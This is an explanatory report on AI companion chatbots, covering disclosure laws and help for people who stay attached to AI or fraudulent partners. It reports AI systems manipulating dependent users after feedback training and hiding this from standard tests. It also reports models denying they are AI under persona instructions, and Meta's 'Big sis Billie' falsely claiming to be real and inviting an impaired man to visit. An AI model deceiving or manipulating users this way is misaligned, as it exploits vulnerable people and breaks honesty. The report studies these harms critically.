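An ordinary audit could easily miss this. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. De Freitas's audit might have missed it because GPT-4o played a casual newcomer who showed no sign of depending on the companion. Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

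The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce manipulation aimed at dependent people, at least in a simulation where the researchers decided what those people would reward. Clingy behavior in commercial companions may have other causes. Knox and colleagues suggest that a model could also learn jealous behavior from the fiction and forum posts in its original training data, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companions' responses to goodbyes came from training or from developers' instructions.

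A company could test whether manipulative goodbyes come from training on user feedback or from the character instructions. It would give its model the same instructions before and after that training and count the manipulative goodbyes each time. A rise after training would suggest that the feedback was responsible. If the rate was already high before training, the company could remove the instructions and see whether it fell. It would need to test with simulated users who seem attached as well as casual ones, or it could miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. Outside researchers usually can't run this comparison, because they have access only to the finished app.

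## What AI identity-disclosure rules require and what they can achieve

Lawmakers have concentrated on identity, perhaps partly because anyone who opens a companion chatbot app can check whether it tells them it is an AI, while outsiders usually can't find out why a chatbot tries to keep its users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 US states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter rules for children.

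All 12 states require some disclosure. They differ in when the user has to see it, how often the operator (the company or person offering the chatbot) has to repeat it, and whether the chatbot may contradict it.

### A notice at the start

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must clearly tell users at the start of any interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. The notice can be written or spoken, and it doesn't have to mention AI or whether the chatbot can feel anything. The attorney general enforces the law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

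California requires less of operators when their users are adults. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, an operator must tell adult users that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. A company that advertises "AI girlfriends" could argue that no reasonable person would be misled, and so never notify adults. Tobey and colleagues count California among the states that require disclosure, but for adults the requirement applies only under this condition.

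Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires disclosure in all contexts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that the law doesn't specify the notice's location or exact contents, so companies will have some freedom to make it easy to overlook, as long as they can still call it clear and conspicuous.

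The European Union's AI Act resembles California's law. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than their first interaction. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Act's explanatory preamble adds that providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is also meant for them. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

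The exceptions in California and the EU make sense for someone who has just installed an app, but they are less suitable months later. Chen and Hiniker's participant who stopped his bicycle to look for his AI companion had knowingly started a romance with an AI, so it would have been hard to argue when he signed up that he needed to be told it was one.

### How often users would see a reminder

New York requires operators to repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. Washington requires the same for adults, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that the interval for minors is one hour.

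Most people would rarely see a three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to her companion for 45 minutes before work and an hour and a half at bedtime spends more than two hours a day on it but never reaches three hours in one sitting. In New York, she would still see the daily notice. That notice will probably make up most of the reminders users see, despite the attention the three-hour rule has received.

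It is also unclear what counts as a continuing interaction. Jean Booth exchanged about 44 messages a day with Donnie, spread over her waking hours. If a companion app's user did the same, a regulator could treat the whole day as one interaction or as dozens. The Washington State Legislature's earlier draft, *SHB 2225*, avoided part of this problem by also requiring a notice whenever the user began a new session. Later text kept only the three-hour reminder and the notice at the beginning of "the interaction", though Mondaq takes the latter to mean every time a user begins an interaction.

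California's SB 243 requires reminders every three hours only for users whom the operator knows to be under 18. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required them for every user. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, which will soon replace this rule with a longer list of duties towards children.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its duties start on 1 July. Those duties include a notice to children that the operator must reinforce "periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval. If the old reminder requirement lapses in January, as the text of the law suggests, California will have no reminder rule for anyone for six months. Companies may well keep their reminders running, since they will need them again in July.

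China's internet regulator has proposed tying reminders to the user's behaviour. Its draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025, would require providers to tell users prominently that they are interacting with an AI, and to show a pop-up reminder when someone first uses the service, logs in again, or shows signs of excessive dependence. After two hours of continuous use, another pop-up would suggest a break. The final rules may differ.

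The draft comes closer than any of the American reminder rules to targeting attached users. But to apply it, a provider would have to study users' emotions closely enough to judge who is attached. The provider could use the same information to identify which users are least likely to leave.

### Forbidding the chatbot to claim otherwise

A notice that a chatbot is an AI does little good if the chatbot then denies it. The Washington State Legislature therefore required operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop their companion chatbots from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or saying anything else that conflicts with the notice. The earlier draft would have required operators to prevent such claims outright. Under the softer wording, a company whose chatbot occasionally makes one may have a defence if it took sensible precautions.

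Tobey and colleagues say Washington's law goes furthest of the 12, because several other states ban such claims only when the user is a minor. New York had no ban of this kind until 28 October 2026, when its governor signed S9051B. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 features that operators may not offer to users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The ban covers any output suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive, experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

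This goes well beyond forbidding lies. The text mentions "fictional" human characters as well as real ones, so a literal reading would bar a chatbot from playing a human detective in a story with a 15-year-old who knows it is a story.

New York's ban will also affect some adults. An operator may offer the forbidden features only if it has checked the user's age with an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. An adult who refuses the check should get the same restricted companion as a child. An adult who passes can have a companion that claims to love her, and S9051B doesn't prohibit it from claiming to be human.

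Adam's Law takes a similar approach in California. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to prevent claims that a companion is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" and to stop it from expressing romantic interest in a child. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone most of these protections. But an operator that checks ages and excludes children has few duties under the new law. An adults-only romance app would therefore have to give its users little more than SB 243's conditional notice.

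| Rule | Starts | Notice at the start | Reminder | Claiming to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all users | 5 Nov 2025 | Yes, at most once a day | Every three hours | No specific ban |
| New York, minors and users of unchecked age | 1 Jan 2027 | As above | As above | Banned |
| California, all users | 1 Jan 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | None | No specific ban |
| California, children | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Periodic | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
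| Washington, all users | 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Every three hours, or hourly for minors | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
| EU, Article 50 | 2 Aug 2026 | Unless obvious | None | No specific ban |

Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Jim Steyer of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, who called New York's new law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that, before the governor signed the bill, the Business Council of New York State warned it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

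In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) reports a more specific concern from the Future of Privacy Forum. The ban applies to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected sentence might make an operator liable. California's "reasonable measures" standard reduces that risk for careful companies, but it also makes it easier for careless ones to dispute liability. Nor does it help a child who believes a chatbot's claim despite the company's efforts to prevent it.

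None of the rules in the table that apply to all users prevents an AI companion from telling an adult that it loves her, because that doesn't contradict a notice that it isn't human. Operators in all of these places can therefore still use the deception most relevant to someone who already knows she is talking to an AI, unless another law forbids it.

### The AI that nobody labels

A criminal who uses an AI to pose as a widowed engineer won't disclose that it is an AI. Fraud is already a crime, so a $15,000 fine adds little to the risk, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators are ever caught. The companion chatbot laws also don't fit this situation well. California defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users, and a scammer running an AI through a WhatsApp account doesn't fit that description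 well.

A more promising idea is to make the model disclose that it is an AI, regardless of its deployer's instructions. None of the three commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested in 2025 did this, even when the user objected to talking to an AI posing as a human.

None of the 100 answers from each model contained an admission, so the true rate for each was probably below 3%, at least for those questions and instructions. The researchers used only one set of persona instructions, written for their fake WhatsApp partner. Another set might have produced more admissions, but a criminal needs only one that prevents them. The researchers reported the result to the companies in August 2025.

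Claude's behaviour on the China-based studio's dating apps in 2026 suggests the same thing. But nobody there asked the model a fixed set of direct questions, so the case doesn't show how often current models deny being an AI when a user sincerely asks.

Companies have a legitimate reason to let models play humans. A novelist may want a model to speak as a Victorian doctor without repeatedly breaking character to say that it is an AI, which she already knows. The model could stay in character for her and still answer truthfully when someone appears to be asking in earnest. It would sometimes misjudge whether a question was sincere, but an unwanted admission in a story does far less harm than a false denial to someone who is about to buy a plane ticket to meet the character.

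Even a much more honest model would not stop a determined criminal. If it admitted to being an AI 90% of the time, software could check each reply before sending it, discard any admissions and ask again. Getting a denial would take ten attempts on average, which would take seconds and cost very little. If the model never denied being an AI, the criminal could switch to an open-source model like those in *Cheap Date?* or have the software send a prewritten denial. Honest answers would help most against people too careless to take these steps, and there are probably plenty of them.

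Regulators would also struggle to find hidden AI partners from the messages alone. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 invented week-long conversations that followed the early stages of romance baiting. OpenAI's tool flagged the most, 18.8%, but always for the wrong reason, such as classing an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. The tools screened for abuse or more obvious crimes, and a fraudster who is building trust writes much like any friendly person.

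Disclosure rules can do more against companies that hide their AI but operate in public, as the dating-app studio did. If a law covers such an app, a prosecutor can build a case on the missing notice without proving that any particular message was false. App stores and payment companies would also have a clear reason to drop the app. It is less clear that a New York court could collect a fine from a studio in China.

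Such an app shows another weakness of identity notices. When the studio's gig workers sent AI-written replies, telling users they were "not communicating with a human" would arguably have been false, but giving no notice would have been misleading. The same problem arises with Koorimannil, who typed as Ella with the help of AI software. Ella's victims were not talking to a chatbot, which is what these laws regulate.

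If a company that has been hiding its use of AI decides to obey a new disclosure law, its existing users will learn that their partners are artificial. A man who has spent eight months with a supposed nurse in Seattle could open the app on 1 January 2027 and find a notice saying that she is an AI. He would have lost someone, and might have nobody to tell. Someone who joins the next day would see the same notice before becoming attached, and could close the app. The notice rules in New York, California and Washington don't distinguish between these two users.

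### Big sis Billie

A label can also fail to protect a person who needs it. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI persona created by Meta. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was real, and invited him to visit, giving him an address in New York and a door code. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set off despite his family's efforts to stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

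Meta had labelled the chatbot with a line at the top of the conversation stating that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed the line off the screen. The persona's profile also carried a small "AI" mark, next to a blue tick like those Meta uses for verified accounts.

An advance label would therefore not have saved him unless it had been much harder to miss. A three-hour reminder probably wouldn't have appeared, because the whole transcript, according to Reuters, ran to only about a thousand words, which takes a few minutes to read. A notice at the start of each day might have helped if he had read and understood it, but he would still have had to choose between believing the notice and believing a chatbot that posed as a friendly woman and told him the opposite.

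Washington's rule against contradicting the notice comes closest to covering what happened. A company might argue that a chatbot calling itself "real" isn't claiming to be human. But inviting a user to a flat in New York is hard to reconcile with a notice that the host isn't human. If Meta had prevented both the claim and the invitation, it would have removed the user's reason for making the journey.

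However, that law doesn't take effect until 2027, and New Jersey is not among the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues counted. The strictest rules in New York and California protect children, and he was 76. An adult with dementia or a brain injury can easily pass an age check, and may then get the kind of companion that lawmakers considered too dangerous for a 17-year-old. He was also nothing like the reasonable person in California's law or the observant and circumspect person in Article 50, although the recital about disability should count in favour of such users in Europe.

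We can't tell from this case how often labels fail, because people who read a label and close the chat don't make the news. As far as the published transcript shows, Wongbandue never settled on the belief that Billie was an AI, so his case isn't an example of attachment persisting after someone learns the truth. When he asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot gave him a false answer. For someone in his position, the most useful rule is one that requires chatbots to answer that question truthfully.

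### The argument against reminders

Users who already know they are talking to an AI learn nothing new from truthful answers about its identity. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. They didn't run an experiment on reminders, so their argument depends on how well findings from other research apply.

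One argument against relying on reminders is that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are chatbots and become attached anyway. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it "a mistake to assume" that reminders will significantly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

The evidence for this is good but limited. The Reddit users who wear rings for their AI partners would learn nothing from a notice that those partners aren't human. But studies of people who are already attached can't show whether they would have been more attached without a label, and Kleinert's participants felt slightly less close to a partner labelled as an AI.

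Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect a machine to judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A notice that the chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage a user to tell it more.

Research supports parts of this argument. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people were less afraid of being judged when they got support from an AI. But the argument also predicts that people will write more to a partner labelled as an AI, and the studies that measured this found the opposite. People wrote less to a partner labelled as an AI in Kleinert's experiment, and less to "Chatbot D12" than to the identical "Sam". All of these participants were talking to a new partner, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may react differently. Still, on present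 evidence, this prediction looks like the weakest part of the case.

The argument that disclosure can cause distress is harder to dismiss. Users can take comfort in a companion and still be sad that it is artificial, which the researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius warns that if someone writes to a chatbot because she has nobody else, a banner saying it isn't a person may make her feel even more alone.

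A reminder that a chatbot is an AI can hurt users who already know this, because it can bring a painful fact to mind without changing what they believe. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a letter addressed to him can still ruin her morning. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbot notices have this effect, how bad it is, or whether people get used to them. Many users probably stop reading the notices after seeing the same banner dozens of times.

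The most serious warning is Campos-Castillo's suggestion that telling a user her companion can't be reached in this reality might encourage her to attempt suicide to join it in another. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo points to two teenagers who had used chatbots and died by suicide. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community that tries to move between realities. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a man who had told his companion he would go to her when he died.

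These cases show that some users have such thoughts, but not that a reminder caused them. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it is unclear whether interest in "shifting" led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. A notice that a companion isn't human doesn't contradict the idea that it lives somewhere else, so a bare reminder could be useless to someone with that belief, even if it did no harm.

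The enacted section of New York's law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, but part of the debate concerns a notice the state doesn't require. Higley's interview describes the law as making companies remind users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". A separate New York State Senate bill included a scripted notice in bold capitals, but that bill isn't law.

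A user who has always known that her companion is an AI may still hope it cares about her. A notice that the AI has no emotions would address that hope directly. It might weaken her attachment more than the current notice does, but it would probably hurt her more too. It would also require companies to state as fact something people disagree about, whereas nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human.

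### The case for keeping them

The politicians behind New York's law had in mind users who are not already in love with an AI companion. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, assembly member Alex Bores said that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human. In his view, a reminder interrupts that process. The governor's announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, likewise lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Bores may be right, but no trial has tested this either. A reminder might also work simply because it interrupts the conversation, in which case a message on an unrelated subject would work as well.

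Informed consent is a better reason for reminders. Many people in the Reddit community began using an AI for work and fell in love by accident. Seeing a label while getting help with a spreadsheet isn't consent to a romance six months later. A reminder doesn't create consent either, but it gives the user another chance to decide whether she wants to continue the relationship. If she is content, it takes her a few seconds. This argument holds even if reminders don't reduce attachment, because a person can be entitled to a fact that doesn't change how she feels.

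Reminders are also useful for people whose beliefs about an AI partner are wrong or unsteady. A child may not grasp what it means for a friend to be software, and an adult with memory problems may forget a label they understood last week. The experiences of well-informed users are poor evidence of how reminders affect either group. Adam's Law sensibly requires a format appropriate to a child, since a nine-year-old may not understand the phrase "artificially generated and not human".

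Finally, a notice requirement gives prosecutors something simple to check. A screen recording can prove that a company showed no notice, while proving that it manipulated a lonely user takes experts, internal documents and probably years. States can sue without such rules. Levy reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. But a specific duty to disclose makes straightforward cases easier to prove.

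Disclosure rules also create a risk that a company will point to its label as proof that nobody was deceived. SB 243 partly addresses this because its duties add to those under other laws, so a Californian company that displays the notice can still be liable for other things it did to the user. But a jury may be less sympathetic to someone who clicked past hundreds of notices.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when to pause them, for example while someone is seeking comfort because she feels isolated. They don't ask lawmakers to abandon reminders. Pausing is humane, but the most dependent users would then see the fewest reminders, and a company that earns money from long conversations could classify many of them as too sensitive to interrupt. New York's daily notice avoids much of this difficulty because it comes at the beginning of a conversation,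 before most users have confided anything.

A company could test these ideas fairly easily on its adult users. It would randomly assign some to see only the notice the law requires, and others to see that notice with a line about emotion or a suggestion to take a break. In a state that requires no notice, it could add a group that sees none. After some weeks, it would compare the groups' attachment, loneliness and time spent in the app. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to detect a modest change in average attachment.

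Detecting rare harms would require a far larger study. If one user in 1,000 had a suicidal crisis in a given month, and a new notice raised that to 1.5 in 1,000, the company would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These rates are invented, but the true ones would probably also require a very large study. The company would also have to be ready to stop the trial early if one group fared worse.

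Starting in July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services during the previous year. The reports can include only those counts and the companies' protocols. Without the number of users, or a record of who had just seen a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, a rise in referrals could mean that reminders are causing distress, that companies have got better at noticing it, or that more people are using chatbots.

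## Protecting people who stay attached after disclosure

Police, banks and families have years of experience with people who keep sending money to an online partner after being told the partner is a fraud. Those cases involved human fraudsters, but they give some idea of how many people stop paying after a warning and what others can do for those who don't.

### Warning letters in Western Australia

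Since 2013, officials in Western Australia's Project Sunbird have written to people who appear to be sending money to fraudsters. Police search financial records for transfers to five West African countries. According to WA ScamNet, the state's scam-reporting service, they then set aside ordinary payments, such as those from African residents to relatives at home. Most of the remaining senders are in a relationship with someone they have never met in person. The first letter goes to the household and warns of a possible scam. Anyone who keeps sending money gets a second, more detailed letter addressed to them by name.

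WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* gives these results for 2014–15:

| Letter | Stopped paying in the next three months | Still not paying at a later check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 72% |
| Second | 62% | 50% |

About one in 13 of those who stopped paying after the first letter started again, as did about one in five of those who stopped after the second. If everyone who kept paying after the first letter got a second, 14 of every 100 people sent the first letter would still be paying after both.

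The true share may be higher. About a third of the 4,708 letters officials had sent since 2013 were follow-ups, or roughly one for every two first letters. Because 64% to 72% of people stopped after the first letter, one would expect closer to one follow-up for every three first letters. Either many people started paying again later or some got several follow-ups.

The scheme also had no comparison group. Some recipients would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or saw through the fraud, and some may never have planned a second payment. The police data covered only those five countries, so a victim who switched to gift cards would have counted as having stopped. Scamwatch, a national service, reported that about 60% of people who got similar letters elsewhere in Australia stopped for at least six weeks, but an official there warned against firm conclusions.

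Even so, the letters probably made a difference. If these payments normally ended at random after an average of a year, only about 22% would end in any three-month period. The figures can't show whether the people who stopped paying also stopped writing to the partner or loving them.

Detectives visit some of the people who carry on after disclosure. Community News' *Scammers target vulnerable* reports that officers compare these visits to telling someone that a loved one has died.

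### Freezing accounts

A letter leaves the reader free to keep paying, but Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police temporarily stop the payments. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025), the minister who introduced the bill, described a 64-year-old woman who had spent about two years paying a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would come to Singapore to marry her. Police and her family told her it was a scam, but by the time she accepted this she had lost about S$400,000.

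Under a restriction order, banks suspend a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days and police can extend it five times, after which it must lapse even if the person still intends to pay. The person can apply for money to live on and appeal to the Commissioner of Police. Police are supposed to try every other option before using an order, such as having a trusted brother or sister monitor a joint account.

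Sun told parliament that police expected to issue five to ten orders a month. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports only 18 in the first year, less than a third of the low end of that forecast. The brief doesn't give the number of orders that involved a romance or explain the gap. Persuasion may have worked more often than police expected, perhaps helped by the threat of an order, or police may have been reluctant to use the power.

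The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that nine of the first 12 orders were still in force in mid-February. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay, and two had run for the maximum time. Those two people had presumably spent about six months under restrictions without convincing police that they were safe. Three completed orders are far too few to give a success rate, but they show that an account freeze can end while the person is still at risk.

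British banks can use milder measures. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, examined 60 romance frauds at six firms for *Combating romance fraud* (2025). In 42% of cases, the customer misled the bank about the payment, and one customer presented fabricated documents, so bank staff can't rely on asking what the money is for. Staff also sometimes missed obvious signs. In one case, they approved a payment after the customer explained that a "partner" in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq.

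Other staff were more persistent. One firm called a victim 11 times in six weeks. Some firms capped daily transfers, stopped customers from adding new payees, or blocked online banking so that customers had to phone. One closed a victim's account after everything else had failed, though the FCA found that some victims opened accounts elsewhere. The FCA chose only cases in which the customer had lost money, so its review can't show how often these measures work.

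Banks also tended to ignore relatives. One victim's father reported the fraud to a branch, which did nothing because he had no authority over the account. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000 in total.

Minnesota allows banks to hold an older customer's transactions for three weeks if they suspect fraud or financial abuse. *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety* (DeLiema, 2025) reports 638 investigations in 2024, with holds in 19% of them. The holds protected $8 million, but the published summary doesn't report what happened to the money after the holds ended.

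DeLiema also interviewed 12 customers or their representatives and reports anger and mistrust towards the banks. *Financial Protection vs Autonomy* (Gao, DeLiema and Bindra, 2025), which apparently describes the same interviews, reports that more than half appreciated the bank's intention. Both may be true, since a person can understand why a bank froze her account and still be furious. A few customers had lasting problems, such as lower credit scores or being dropped by credit card companies.

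### When stopping a payment respects the victim

In Singapore's public consultation, around 90% of respondents supported the new power, while a minority thought it intrusive. Opposition politician Hazel Poa suggested letting people opt out. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, she also warned that being unable to send money to a "lover" could devastate a victim, and asked that police consult a social worker before using the power. Sun replied that a delay could cost someone their life savings, and that victims could ask to see a victim care officer.

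The argument for blocking a payment is strongest when the victim is wrong about what it buys. The woman who paid the oil-rig worker wanted a husband, and the money could never get her one, so stopping her served her own goal. The argument is weaker for the two people in Whitty and Buchanan's study who said they would pay to continue a relationship they knew was false, because they seemed to know what they would get. Still, neither could have known how much they would eventually be asked to pay, and a fraudster has every reason to ask for more.

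Someone who pays a small monthly fee for an honestly labelled AI companion is an ordinary customer. Her family may think it's a waste of money, but that isn't a good enough reason to freeze her account. Singapore's law wouldn't apply to her, because it covers only payments to scammers.

People who expect to be tempted can also restrict themselves. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that can't be transferred digitally. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked up close to S$49 billion. A woman who knows she may want to send money late at night can lock her savings beforehand, much as some women in abusive relationships moved to another city to keep from going back. Locking her own savings respects her choices better than a police order does, but it helps only if she can already see the danger. A companion app could similarly let users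 set a monthly spending limit that takes several days to raise.

None of these measures makes her miss the partner less, and under the earlier model, a block makes staying in contact cheaper. But a block gives other people time to help without each conversation costing her thousands.

### Helping without demanding agreement

Families often use that time to argue. In *Support to those affected*, the University of Essex advises them not to fixate on getting the victim to "snap out of it". It recommends keeping the victim safe, getting her back in touch with other people and stopping the payments. In its view, she will probably see the relationship clearly only after she has started to recover. Families might begin with small, gentle social outings, and professionals should expect her to stay in contact with the fraudster for a while.

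The Essex advice not to keep arguing seems to conflict with Project Sunbird, where a blunt letter was apparently enough for most people. But families mostly need advice about the people for whom a letter isn't enough. A sister who has explained the fraud four times has little to gain from a fifth explanation, and may lose the victim's trust. One of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees cut off a friend because the friend had been right about the fraud. The Essex advice is sensible, but nobody appears to have compared families who follow it with families who keep arguing.

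Patience is much safer once a payment limit is in place, because each extra week of contact gives the fraudster another chance to ask for money.

Support groups may be the best way to restore contact with people who won't judge. In *The Healing Power of Peer Support* (2026), Kieffer and Armeson report that over 90% of participants in FightCybercrime's romance scam groups avoided scams afterwards. However, Armeson runs the organisation, and the article gives no comparison group or follow-up period. Nearly half of participants had dealt with two or more criminals before recovering, so avoiding another would be an achievement. But people who stay in a support group may already be more ready to leave the relationship than those who don't.

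*The Role of Online Peer Support Groups* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that 87% of 67 survey participants said their group had provided valuable resources. This figure measures satisfaction rather than attachment. Jean Booth kept paying Donnie for about three months after joining a group, so support may take a while to help.

There is even less evidence on counselling. Whitty and Buchanan recommend sending victims immediately to counsellors who understand this crime. They suggest adapting a method for grief in which the person acknowledges the loss, expresses the emotions, gives up hope of a reunion and builds new relationships, but they didn't test this adaptation. Some interviewees found that writing about the experience helped, while telling their story to the media often made things worse, especially when they had not told their families first.

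DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) write in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that there is very little research on what protects older people from fraud. There is also very little research on how to help people who already know they were deceived.

### What an AI system could do differently

An AI companion can act during the conversation, which a bank or police force can't. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following measures on people who had just learned that their partner was an AI.

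| Possible protection | Closest existing test |
|---|---|
| Declining to claim humanity or love | Warm and cold chatbots compared over a month |
| Noticing payments or isolation | Researchers sorted signs of overreliance in chats |
| Explaining how the bond formed | Researchers showed users a companion's hidden plans |
| Ending a persona gradually | Design prototypes, with no trial |
| Directing the user to other people | Apparently none |

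The best evidence concerns warmth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports one extra case of apparent dependency for every 23 users of a warm model. This rose to one for every 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm model to political conversations with a cold one. That comparison changes both the topic and the model, so making the model colder would not have that large an effect by itself.

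These participants had also never lost a warmer partner. An existing user whose companion suddenly turned formal might react like the people who grieved after an update. A companion could stop making false claims without becoming cold. For example, it could still ask a user how her mother's operation went, without claiming to have lain awake worrying. Whether users would find that comforting or cruel is unknown.

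To detect when users are in trouble, a system needs signs to look for. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies signs of emotional overreliance in people's chats with AI companions and the harms that appear alongside them. Treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with harm 27 times, more than any other sign. The most common harm was negative emotion, such as when users felt the AI hadn't paid them enough attention. These counts don't show that seeing the AI as a companion caused the harm, and many users are probably happy seeing it that way.

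A companion app can see a user's conversations and its own charges but not transfers from the user's bank, while the bank can see payments but not the conversations that led to them. The app could still detect that a user has mentioned a loan twice and no longer talks about her friends, but it would often be wrong about who is in trouble. In a hypothetical example, 1% of 100,000 users are in serious trouble, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 5,750 people, of whom only 800, or about 14%, would be in trouble. This suggests that the app should respond with a question or an offer of help rather than by locking the account.

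The longer debriefings in Ross's experiments and Yun's study of a companion's hidden plans give some indirect support for explaining to users how the bond formed. A useful explanation would be specific. For example, it might show a user that the system had stored a remark about her father's death and had instructions to bring it up whenever her replies became shorter. It should also address the declarations of love directly, since a user can go on believing them, as Vera did.

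Directing users to other people would reverse what some companions do now. Chen and Hiniker report that when one young woman told her AI companion that her parents didn't support her going to a concert, it answered that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. In their other study, a participant said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A better companion would avoid taking sides against people when it has only the user's account of them. It could also help a user write a message to someone close, such as a sister, which is easier than calling a helpline. But some users have nobody to write to, and a peer group would be more useful to them.

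### Who should break the news

A user may believe her partner when she believes nobody else, as Booth did when her friends doubted Donnie. Users of AI companions also tend to see the companion as separate from the company that runs it. A notice from the company could therefore look like an attack on the partner, and the user might wait for the partner to deny it. If the partner confirmed it instead, she would have less reason to doubt it.

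But a persona that discloses the deception can also choose how to present it, as Vera's deceiver did in his confession. An AI whose training rewarded it for keeping users in the conversation might do something similar, even with no criminal behind it.

One solution would be for the company to write the disclosure and show it outside the chat. The persona would then confirm it in words the model couldn't change, without declarations of love or requests, and pause for a while. Users could take their questions to a person, or to a plain assistant with access to the records. The correction in the study of AI-promoted conspiracy theories worked in a similar way. No experiment seems to have compared how attached users respond to these messengers.

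A criminal won't cooperate with any of this, so police, a bank or a relative would have to tell the victim. If a model provider cut off a fraudulent dating service, its personas might stop replying, and thousands of users could lose someone without learning why. The provider may not know who those users are, but it could at least require the service to pass on a notice, or ask app stores to do so.

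Whoever discloses the deception should be able to check on the person the next day, because an on-screen banner provides no way to find out whether the reader is safe. The FCA found that some banks had failed to take proper safeguarding steps after a confirmed fraud, and it mentions a victim who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

Victims may also become attached to a kind helper. Some fraud victims fell in love with the police officers who told them about the fraud. Being cold wouldn't solve this, since victims who met dismissive officers described them as unhelpful. An AI helper might be even easier to fall in love with, because it would be available at any hour and would never lose patience. Chen and Hiniker cite reports of people replacing their therapist with an AI companion.

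Several precautions seem reasonable, though untested. A helper can say at the start how many times they will talk. More than one person can share the calls. An AI assistant in this role doesn't need to have a human name or face, or to show interest in the user's day. In a group, the person also doesn't have to rely on any single member.

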